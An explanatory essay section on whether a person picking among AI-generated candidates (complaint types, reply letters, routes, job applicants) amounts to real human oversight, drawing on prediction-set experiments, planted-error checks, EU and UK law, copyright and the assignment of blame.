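The guarantee is an average over cases. A 95% guarantee means that, of the lists the method makes for many patients, 95% will contain the right disease. For patients with a rare disease, the lists may contain it less often. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the example of a patient whose list contains diseases B and D, and interprets this as a 95% probability that he has one of them, which the guarantee does not strictly imply.

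New cases also have to resemble the old ones. When Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues added heavy blur, snow or frost to photographs in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), coverage typically dropped from about 95% to around 80%. If the shop starts to sell garden furniture, its 99 old complaints about sofas no longer guarantee coverage for new complaints.

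### When a shorter list pays

Suppose a clerk names the right type of complaint 70% of the time on her own, and 85% of the time when she picks from a list that contains it. If she has to pick from the list, and it contains the right type in 95% of cases, she is right in 0.95 × 85%, or about 81%, of cases, a gain of 11 percentage points. If the list contains the right type in less than about 82% of cases (70 divided by 85), she would do better without it.

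The 85% isn't fixed, though. Higher coverage requires longer lists, which are harder to pick from. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) describes the two extremes. An expert who always recognises the right label is right whenever the list contains it. Someone who guesses has an accuracy equal to the coverage divided by the number of labels on the list. With three labels and 95% coverage, the expert scores 95% and the guesser 32%. If the shop doubles the list to six labels to reach 99% coverage, the expert's score rises to 99% and the guesser's falls to 16.5%.

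### Answers outside the list

These sums are for a clerk who can only give answers that are on the list. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues argue for this restriction. If people may ignore the list, the result depends on whether they know when to ignore it, and research on AI advice has found no reliable way to teach them that. Their own evidence came from simulated choosers.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested this question with 2,751 people, who gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 photographs obscured by visual noise. Each photograph showed one of 16 things, such as a bear, a clock or a truck. People were right 76% of the time without help, and the classifier was right 84.8% of the time. One version of the test let people answer only from the list, while the other added an "Other" button that let them give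 any of the remaining labels.

People were more accurate without the button at every level of coverage that was worth using. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain that people who had the button gave the right answer when it was missing from the list less often than they got a photograph wrong when the answer was on the list. The second count overstates the button's harm because it includes people who picked a wrong label from the list, which they could also have done without the button. The comparison of overall accuracy doesn't have this problem.

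A rejection option can do harm if the user also rejects lists that contain the right answer. Suppose 5% of lists lack the right answer, and the clerk rejects half of those and then finds the right answer half the time. The option raises her accuracy by 1.25 percentage points. Now suppose she also rejects 2% of the lists that do contain the right answer. She gets all of those cases wrong, when she would have got 85% of them right by choosing from the list. This lowers her accuracy by 1.6 points, more than the option gained her.

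If people kept the same habits, a "none of these" button would start to do more good than harm once more than about 6% of lists lacked a right answer. The share can be far higher for AI-written work. In the security tests by Wu and colleagues, for 56% of the tasks, no model wrote a program that was both working and secure. The photograph experiment therefore supports restricting people to a list that is very likely to contain a right answer, but not removing "none of these" from a tool that offers whatever a model wrote. Even Straitouri, Wang and colleagues say that an expert should be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances.

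### Prediction sets against other kinds of help

A list whose length varies might help more than one of fixed length. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested this with 450 people on three tasks. Participants identified objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, emotions in Reddit comments, or types of names in Wikipedia sentences. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three likeliest answers, and 50 saw a variable-length prediction set that contained the right answer about as often. Those shown a list could also give an answer that wasn't on it.

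The table gives the differences in accuracy, in standard deviations of the participants' scores.

| Task | Average length of prediction set | Top three over no help | Prediction set over no help | Prediction set over top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 1.68 | 0.3 (could be chance) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 2.49 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 1.82 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

People were more accurate with prediction sets on all three tasks. On the emotions task, they were right 59.1% of the time with prediction sets and 55.4% with the top three. Prediction sets also made people faster at the names task but had no clear effect on speed in the other two.

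But the model's first choice was right 67.2% of the time on that task. On the names task, too, the model alone was more accurate than the people it was helping, so a company that cared only about accuracy would have done better there without them.

The gains were also largest when the prediction set contained a single label. People were then approving one suggestion rather than choosing among several, and the single label was a sign that the model was confident. Much of the benefit therefore came from getting people to accept the model's answer when it was probably right, which is useful but is a different skill from catching its mistakes. When the model was bad at recognising an object, such as a bandage or a battery, people with its help tended to do worse than people without it.

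Zhang and colleagues' results are less favourable. They had 600 people label photographs from a list of 1,000 labels. People saw either no suggestions, the model's first choice, its ten likeliest labels with probabilities, or a prediction set. Prediction sets did no better than the other displays on ordinary photographs, and sometimes did worse, but they helped on distorted ones. For the ten hardest distorted photographs, the prediction sets included the right label nine times and the ten likeliest labels included it only twice. Those sets had 91 labels on average, which is a lot to read for one photograph.

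The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. In Cresswell and colleagues' study, both kinds of list included the right answer about equally often, so the prediction sets could do better by being shorter. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the ten most likely labels already included the right one for 98% of ordinary photographs, so a prediction set could add little.

### People who would have been right alone

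A list can improve accuracy on average and still mislead some people. In the clerk's case, 95% coverage means that 5% of lists lack the right type. If she would have been right on 70% of those complaints without the list, it turns 3.5% of all her answers from right to wrong. It turns another 14.25% from wrong to right, for a net gain of about 11 points.

Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, show how to limit this harm before anyone uses the lists. The shop collects *n* complaints that clerks sorted unaided, and counts the number *k* that a clerk got right but whose correct type the list would have left out. To keep the average harm at or below a limit *h*, the shop picks a threshold for which

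(*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *h*.

With 999 complaints and a limit of 1%, *k* can be at most nine. The method assumes that anyone who would be right alone is also right when the list includes the right answer. No experiment can confirm this, because the same person can't judge a complaint for the first time both with and without the list.

On the noisy photographs, the method caused some harm at every degree of narrowing, and the lists that gave the highest accuracy exceeded the 1% limit. A designer therefore has to decide how many people who knew the answer may be misled in order to raise average accuracy.

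*Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) includes an example that shows how far the two aims can diverge. Three labels are possible, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. When the first is correct, the person guesses at random among all three. When the second or third is correct, she picks it 60% of the time and otherwise picks the first. On her own, she is right 49% of the time.

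The best list for her leaves out the most likely label. When she chooses between only the second and third, she never confuses them and is right 60% of the time. Conformal prediction can't produce this list because it adds labels in order of probability, but De Toni and colleagues offer another method that can do better. The better list raises her average accuracy by 11 points, but it also makes her wrong every time the first label is correct. She would otherwise have guessed that label in a third of those cases, so 13% of all her answers change from right to wrong.

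Another approach is to let the person go first. In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026), the person proposes a set of answers and the AI refines it over several rounds. The method limits how often the AI drops a correct answer she proposed, and aims to add correct ones she missed. It doesn't show how well she would pick from the final list.

### Narrowing a series of actions

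In many tasks, each decision changes the options for the next. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play a game in which a wildfire spreads across a map of 100 squares. At each step, the player puts out the fire in one burning square. An AI trained on the game scores every move from 0 to 1, and the player may choose only moves that score within a set margin of the best one. The margin can range from 1, which allows every move, to 0, which leaves almost no choice.

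With the best margin, players did about 30% better than players who could make any move and 2.3% better than the AI alone, although the AI was far better at the game than unaided people. The best margins were around 0.1, so the AI had usually ruled out most of the bad moves, and people added a little by choosing among the good ones. The researchers tried many margins and picked the best after seeing the scores, which makes the result look slightly better than it is.

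A person in this position improves the plan but can't stop it. If the AI misjudges the fire and leaves out the right square, the player can't choose it, and the fire has spread by the next step.

### Why a set of letters has no such guarantee

Conformal prediction needs a fixed list of answers because the software has to score each one. The 16 types of complaint form such a list, but the possible replies to an angry customer are unlimited. Many replies would be acceptable, and a letter can be right in one respect and wrong in another. When a model writes three letters, nothing in the process makes it likely that one of them is fit to send.

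*Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) cites two attempts from 2024 to extend the method to text. *Conformal Language Modeling* draws answers one at a time, drops weak or repetitive ones, and stops when the set looks good enough. The researchers tune the stopping rule on held-out requests so that the set contains at least one acceptable answer with a chosen probability. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* splits a single answer into claims and removes the least certain until the remaining claims are all correct with a chosen probability.

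Both methods need someone to decide which held-out answers are acceptable. If the shop's checker overlooks return deadlines, the method will certify sets in which every letter gives the wrong deadline. If, for 10% of requests, every letter the model could write has the wrong deadline, coverage can't exceed 90%, however many letters it draws. When a set does contain a good letter, the clerk still has to find it.

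The original method works for parts of a letter that have a fixed list of answers. The shop could use it to list which remedies a customer probably wants (a refund, a replacement or a repair) and have the model write one letter for each.

### A button to refuse, and an answer of one's own

For ordinary AI-written candidates, then, designers have to rely on measures without a guarantee. The simplest is a clear rejection option, such as a "none of these" button, though having one doesn't make people notice that they need it, as Prasad and colleagues' date patterns showed. The button takes no time unless someone uses it, so it probably wouldn't annoy anyone. If the clerk uses it, she has to write her own letter, which would take about two and a half minutes longer, based on figures from the study of legislators' mail.

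A more demanding measure is to have people write down their own answer before they see the AI's candidates. A clerk who has just typed "replacement, 30 days" can compare the letters with that answer, not just with each other, and is more likely to notice "14 days".

The evidence for this comes from people judging single pieces of AI advice rather than choosing among several options. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They seem to have become more willing to reject the advice rather than better at judging it. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion, perhaps because they had already committed to an answer. They found the AI less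 useful, but they didn't take longer.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested 199 people on ways to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Taken together, these groups followed wrong advice less often than people who were shown the advice and an explanation immediately, though they still followed some of it. Participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings. The designs also gave more help to people who enjoy hard thinking than to people who don't, though the latter may need it more.

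The added time depends on how much of an answer the tool requires. Zhang, Lu and Zhu (2025), in *DOCUEVAL*, describe document-assessment software that makes reviewers complete a whole evaluation before they see the AI's. This gives up most of the time the AI could have saved. They demonstrated the software on one research paper and didn't test whether reviewers caught more errors. The clerk needs to write only one line, with the remedy and the deadline. If that takes her 15 seconds, it adds 25 minutes to a day of 100 letters.

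How the tool uses people's answers also matters. In *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, Paat and Shen (2025) use people's first answers to decide whose judgement to count, excluding anyone whose answer isn't on the AI's list. This made the group more accurate in simulations based on real people's answers. But when the list lacks the right answer, the method excludes everyone who gave it.

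### Highlights and single candidates

DOCUEVAL also highlights where the reviewer and the AI disagree. This can expose a flaw that all the candidates share, because the reviewer's own answer isn't one of the candidates. A tool that highlights only the differences between candidates would miss such a flaw. If all three letters give a deadline of 14 days, the tool leaves the deadline unmarked, even if it is wrong, and draws the clerk's attention to differences in the greetings.

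What the software marks matters even within a single candidate. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, had 30 programmers work with AI-written code. Marking the parts that the model had been least likely to write didn't help. Marking the parts that a programmer would probably have to change made people faster and their edits better targeted, and they preferred it. Good highlighting therefore doesn't seem to slow people down or annoy them, but someone has to know where errors tend to be. It would make sense for the shop to mark every date, sum and promise, even those on which the letters agree.

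Showing candidates one at a time has the user approve or reject each one instead of picking from a set. In research on police line-ups, witnesses who see the faces one by one choose someone less often than those who see them all together, whether or not the culprit is present. Psychologists still dispute whether these witnesses are also better at telling the culprit from innocent people.

For letters, the case for judging options one at a time rests on calculation. In the earlier example, a clerk who split one minute among three letters sent a flawed one about 15% of the time. If she instead gives each letter a full minute and sends the first in which she finds nothing wrong, she sends a flawed one about 8% of the time. She reads 1.14 letters on average, so the change adds about eight seconds per request. She loses the gain in quality from comparing letters, and may be annoyed that she can't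 see the others. The tool could partly address this by showing them after she has judged the first.

### Pauses and planted errors

A forced pause makes people wait before they can see or accept a candidate. Waiting was one of the three designs that Buçinca and colleagues combined in their main comparison, so the result is weak evidence for a pause by itself. A half-minute pause on each letter adds 50 minutes over 100 letters. If each flaw caught before sending saves the shop 40 minutes, as in the earlier example, the pause breaks even when it stops one extra flawed letter in every 80. It won't do that if the clerk spends the half minute on something else. Pausing only on letters that promise money would take less time and be less irritating.

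People also stop looking for things they rarely find, and planted errors address that problem. In an experiment published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Their 2007 paper, *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, attributed the extra misses to people becoming more willing to say that nothing was there, even though they could still tell images with a target from those without. Several remedies failed, but a short practice block with many targets and immediate feedback kept people alert through a later stretch with few targets.

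People may need feedback for planted errors to make them more careful. In Beck and colleagues' study of emissions figures, people who began with several wrong figures in a row were no more careful afterwards. A shop that plants errors should therefore tell the clerk as soon as she misses one.

Planted errors are also the only measure here that lets the shop estimate how well its check works. Two planted sets per 100 letters take the clerk perhaps two minutes a day and give about 40 tests in a month. If she misses half of them, her true miss rate probably lies between 35% and 65%. This estimate is imprecise but far better than asking her whether she reads the letters. Staff may resent being tested, which none of these experiments measured.

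If only one of three letters contains the planted flaw, a clerk may avoid it because she dislikes its tone, and the shop will credit her with catching the flaw. To test whether she judges the letters at all, the shop must plant the flaw in all three, so that the only right response is to refuse them all or correct the one she picks. The software must also hold back whatever she sends from such a set, so that the test doesn't give a customer the wrong deadline.

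## When a pick counts as human oversight

A pick counts as human oversight if the person could have noticed a bad output and kept it from going further. A company can log every click on a candidate as a human decision, whether or not it meets that condition.

### Four conditions

A pick works as a check if the person choosing:

1. has what she needs to tell good candidates from bad ones, such as the shop's return policy or a patient's record
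2. can reject every candidate at a cost she can bear
3. has the time and skill to judge them
4. has the authority to make a refusal stick, so that nobody sends the letter anyway or punishes her for stopping it

Where a tool allows editing, correcting a flaw does the same job as refusing the candidate.

A weakness in any one of these lets bad sets through, and small weaknesses compound. Suppose all three letters in a set give the wrong deadline. The clerk has time to read properly on 80% of requests, and when she does, she spots the error 70% of the time. She acts on 80% of the errors she spots, and her manager backs her in 90% of those cases. She then stops about 40% of the bad sets (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9). If the manager always overruled her, she would stop none.

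Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed a similar list in 2024 that also requires the overseer to have fitting intentions. This matters if the shop pays its clerks per letter, because a clerk who meets the other conditions would still lose money by refusing.

### A reply button, two drafts and three routes

In the first of three invented cases, a Gmail user gets the message "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?" with three suggested replies. Her pick meets all four conditions because she knows whether she is free, she can read the replies in seconds, she can ignore them and type her own, and nobody else can send one for her.

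The furniture clerk has the same kind of button, but the return deadline is the shop's rule, not a fact about her own diary. If the rule isn't on her screen and she has 100 letters to answer, her click is a reasonable check on the tone and the remedy but almost no check on the deadline. So whether the button provides oversight depends on which flaws the shop expects her to stop.

Suppose a parent writes to a doctor that a child is vomiting, very thirsty and losing weight, and software offers the doctor two draft replies that both give advice on stomach viruses. The doctor has the child's record, the training to recognise possible diabetic ketoacidosis, and the authority to reject both drafts. She could write her own reply in a few minutes. But doctors in Biro and colleagues' experiment, who had similar advantages and reviewed single drafts, missed the errors in two thirds of the faulty drafts.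 A second draft with the same omission gives her no new reason to notice it. Her pick is a much better check if she reads the parent's message and decides how to respond before she opens the drafts.

Suppose planning software offers an army officer three routes for a fuel convoy, ranked by speed and risk. She has ten minutes to choose, which is too little time to find out whether the risk figures are based on this morning's photographs of a bridge or last month's. If she refuses all three, a unit will run out of fuel unless her staff have kept a plan of their own. As in the agenda-setter model, she will accept a worse proposal because her fallback is bad.

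Her authority may also be weaker than her rank suggests, because she has to explain herself if she overrules the software and loses trucks, but can blame the software if she loses them on its top route. Her pick may well improve the plan, but it is a poor check on the planner. Showing the date of the data behind each route and keeping a human-made plan ready would help with two of her problems.

### Recruiters who feel in control

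People can fail these conditions and still feel in charge. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters between September and December 2025. The recruiters used generative AI to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring sheets, and to summarise CVs and interviews. They overwhelmingly felt that they alone controlled the hiring decisions. Surati and colleagues call the AI an "invisible architect" because it supplied the standards and much of the information behind those decisions.

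One recruiter used an AI agent to screen applicants and moved the 15% it approved to the next stage "almost blindly". She said she still felt in control because "I am still the responsible one", but being answerable for a result is different from determining it. Another recruiter saw no need to double-check the applicants her AI filter had rejected. A third passed AI summaries of interviews to the hiring manager and said people very rarely went back to the transcripts.

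A recruitment director said his team had used an AI-written scoring sheet without noticing that item seven didn't belong on it. The interviewers had asked nothing about that item, and the sheet led to inappropriate rankings. Comparing applicants would not have exposed the error, which resembles a shared flaw because the team scored every applicant on the same wrong item.

The interviews are also relevant to skill and authority. Several recruiters said their employers expected them to use AI. One junior recruiter was trying to rely less on ChatGPT because she didn't want to become unable to do her job without it.

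Surati and colleagues contacted 560 people on LinkedIn, and only 19 took part. They didn't observe any hiring decisions, and everyone they interviewed had used generative AI in hiring. The study therefore can't show how many people would have got a job if the recruiters had worked differently. One recruiter didn't trust AI at all for screening, and another wanted none of it in interviews.

Recruiters are not the only people who feel in control. Participants in Ding and colleagues' headline experiment felt about as much in control with AI help as without it.

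### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act puts duties of oversight on "high-risk" systems. These include many systems for hiring, credit and policing, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

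- understand the system's limits and notice when it goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

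These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

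Article 14 doesn't mention choosing among several candidates, and its wording allows two readings. If "output" means each candidate, then a person who picks one has disregarded the others, and a screen with no option to reject them all might comply. If "output" means the whole set, the screen needs that option. The second reading fits the text better, because the overseer must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system at all.

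The article also requires that the system enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but it sets no standard for how many errors they should catch. A company might try to comply by putting a warning on the login page, but the experiments on warnings had mixed results.

The Act's closest thing to a rule about selection covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second check adds little if the same lookalikes fool both people. National or EU law can also waive the rule as disproportionate for police, border and asylum work.

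Most everyday picks fall outside these duties. The furniture shop's letter tool is not high-risk. The Act wouldn't help the officer because it excludes systems used only for military purposes. The doctor's tool would come under the high-risk rules if, for example, it were a medical device that needs outside certification.

### "Meaningful" involvement in data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision could fall outside that rule if a human picks it from AI-generated options, so it matters how much human involvement in the pick is enough.

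The requirement that human involvement be "meaningful" comes from guidance that European regulators adopted in 2018, not from the article itself. Under that guidance, a token gesture isn't enough, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. A company that prepares the options may therefore be legally making the decision, even though somebody else makes the final choice. The court didn't say how strongly a person must rely on a ranked list before this applies.

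The EU may loosen these rules. A European Commission proposal would give companies more freedom to make solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract (Mondaq, *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*). The digital rights network EDRi (2026) warns that human intervention could become a formality. In October, the Council of the EU announced the member states' position on the wider data protection package (*Digital rulebook*, 2026), but in mid-November Turki's *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026) still described the changes as proposals.

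Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it lets ministers specify by regulation which cases qualify.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has drafted a stricter account. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ICO, 2026) says that a reviewer should have suitable training, take the relevant data into account, and assess the decision while she can still affect it. She should also be able to influence the outcome and have the authority to alter it. She should review every decision about a person, so spot checks aren't enough, and neither is designing the system. The ICO's consultation on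 the draft closed on 29 May (ICO, 2026).

Hiring shows why a pick may not count as human oversight. The ICO, a regulator, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*. Managers at these employers were also picking from a set, though the options were job applicants scored by software rather than AI-written text. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that employers generally told managers to review the scores and select people by hand, and argued that this made the involvement meaningful. But the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring applicants. In those cases, they were rubber-stamping the score or not intervening at all.

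Picking from a ranked list thus selects some people and rejects everyone else. The ICO's *Key findings* describes a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. If its managers opened only the 500 highest-scoring applications, the software would have turned down about 9,500 people, however carefully the managers judged those 500. The ICO is concerned that employers may label such tools "decision support" when the tools actually make the decisions.

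The same British Act sets a much lower standard for the intelligence services. A decision is not "entirely automated" if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision", so a button that nobody ever pressed could be enough.

The general rules cover some of the four conditions better than others.

| What the chooser needs | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | ICO draft guidance |
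|---|---|---|
| Information to tell good from bad | Ability to interpret the output and notice anomalies | Attention to the relevant data, and a grasp of the system's limits |
| A bearable way to refuse everything | Power to disregard the output, but nothing on what refusing may cost | Ability to influence the outcome, but nothing on what refusing may cost |
| Time and skill | Competence, training and support, but nothing explicit on time | Training and qualifications, but nothing explicit on time |
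| Authority | Required | Required |

Regulators could interpret broader words such as "support" or "effectively" to cover the missing items. Until they do, an employer could train a clerk, give her full authority to refuse, and set a quota that leaves her twenty seconds for each set of letters.

### Picking and authorship

Whether a pick counts as oversight is a separate question from whether it makes the user an author under copyright law. US copyright protects only what a human author has expressed. In the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone, with the tools generally available at the time, don't give users enough control over an output to make them its author.

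In the Office's view, generating more versions and picking the best doesn't change that. The Office compared repeated prompting to re-rolling dice, because the user gets more outputs to choose from but no more control over how the system makes them.

A photographer who takes 300 pictures and publishes one has also chosen the angle, the lens and the moment, while someone who picks from four generated images may have supplied only a sentence. This difference weakens the objection that the photographer still owns the copyright.

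People can still hold copyright in what they add to AI-generated material. In 2023 the US Copyright Office protected the text of the comic *Zarya of the Dawn* and the arrangement of its words and pictures, but not the individual images, which Midjourney generated. By that reasoning, a shop employee who picks one of four AI-generated sofa pictures gets no copyright in it. If she creatively arranges twenty such pictures in a catalogue, copyright may protect the arrangement.

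The main ruling since then, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, leaves the question of selection open. A federal appeals court held in March 2025 that an author must be human, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. Stephen Thaler had named his machine as the sole author, so the court didn't have to decide whether a user's choices can amount to authorship. Jason Allen's lawsuit raises that issue more directly. He sued in 2024 after the Office refused to register an image that he had made with at least 624 Midjourney prompts and then edited.

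Courts elsewhere may give picks more weight. When the Beijing Internet Court protected an AI-generated picture in 2023, it listed the user's prompts, settings and final selection among the intellectual contributions that justified the decision.

Responsibility for harm is a separate question from authorship. It depends largely on who could and should have prevented the harm, rather than on who shaped the words or the picture. If the clerk sends the letter that promises to pay for a customer's day off work, she may have no copyright in it, but the shop may still have to keep the promise. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, although no employee had picked the chatbot's answer.

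### Who takes the blame

That passenger had a claim against the company. It is harder to say how much blame belongs to an employee who picks and sends a bad output.

One side holds that whoever picks and sends a letter is answerable for it. The clerk was the last person who could have stopped the letter, and nobody forced her to click. If she can blame the software, so can every other clerk, and none of them has a reason to read the letters before sending them. There is some evidence that accountability makes people check. Linda Skitka and colleagues reported in 2000 that people made fewer errors with an automated aid when the researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. Rewards may work less well. In Beck and colleagues' emissions study, a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference.

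The other side argues that this makes the person take the blame for a process she barely controls. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system can take the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

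Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel went out when the system signaled a valve to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The valve stuck open, and the operators believed it was shut while cooling water escaped. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although the panel had misled them. A log entry that reads "chosen by a human from three candidates" could mislead an investigator in a similar way, because it records the click but not that the person chose without a rule, under a quota and with no option to reject the candidates.

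An experiment with suggested messages found that blame shifted in the opposite direction. In *AI as a moral crumple zone*, Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung (2020) compared conversations that went well with ones that went badly, in both an ordinary messaging app and one that suggested replies. When a conversation with suggestions went badly, people assigned some of the responsibility to the AI and held their human partner less responsible. They seemed to see the AI as pushing the partner towards certain words.

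The two accounts are compatible because they concern different people assigning blame, with different stakes. Hohenstein and Jung asked people about a partner in a conversation, where blaming the software does no harm and may preserve goodwill. After an accident, investigators and employers want someone who can explain, pay or resign, and software can't do any of these. Blaming the AI may be fairer to the clerk, but it doesn't help the customer unless the company accepts the blame.

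The four conditions help divide responsibility for a mistake. If the clerk had the return policy in front of her, enough time to read and a button to refuse, and she still sent the wrong deadline, the mistake is largely hers. If the shop gave her only twenty seconds per set, it is largely the shop's. If the software vendor removed the rejection option, the vendor shares the blame. Lack of time is a weaker excuse for professionals. A doctor has the same duty to her patient when she is busy, and if she can't check two drafts properly, she can ignore both and write to the patient herself.

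The shop can test a clerk's claim that she was rushed, since it knows how many letters she had to answer and can measure how often clerks catch planted errors at that pace. This responds to an objection that defenders of the stricter view can raise, that every clerk will claim she was rushed.

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, argued in a 2022 paper on government algorithms that people often can't perform the oversight that policies expect of them, and that such policies can lend legitimacy to flawed systems. Green would place the burden on the institution before anything goes wrong. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes this alternative, in which an agency would have to justify its use of an AI system, evaluate it, and submit it to democratic review and approval. For the army officer's planner, that could mean giving officers sets of three bad routes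 in exercises and counting how often they reject all three, before anyone relies on their picks to protect a real convoy.
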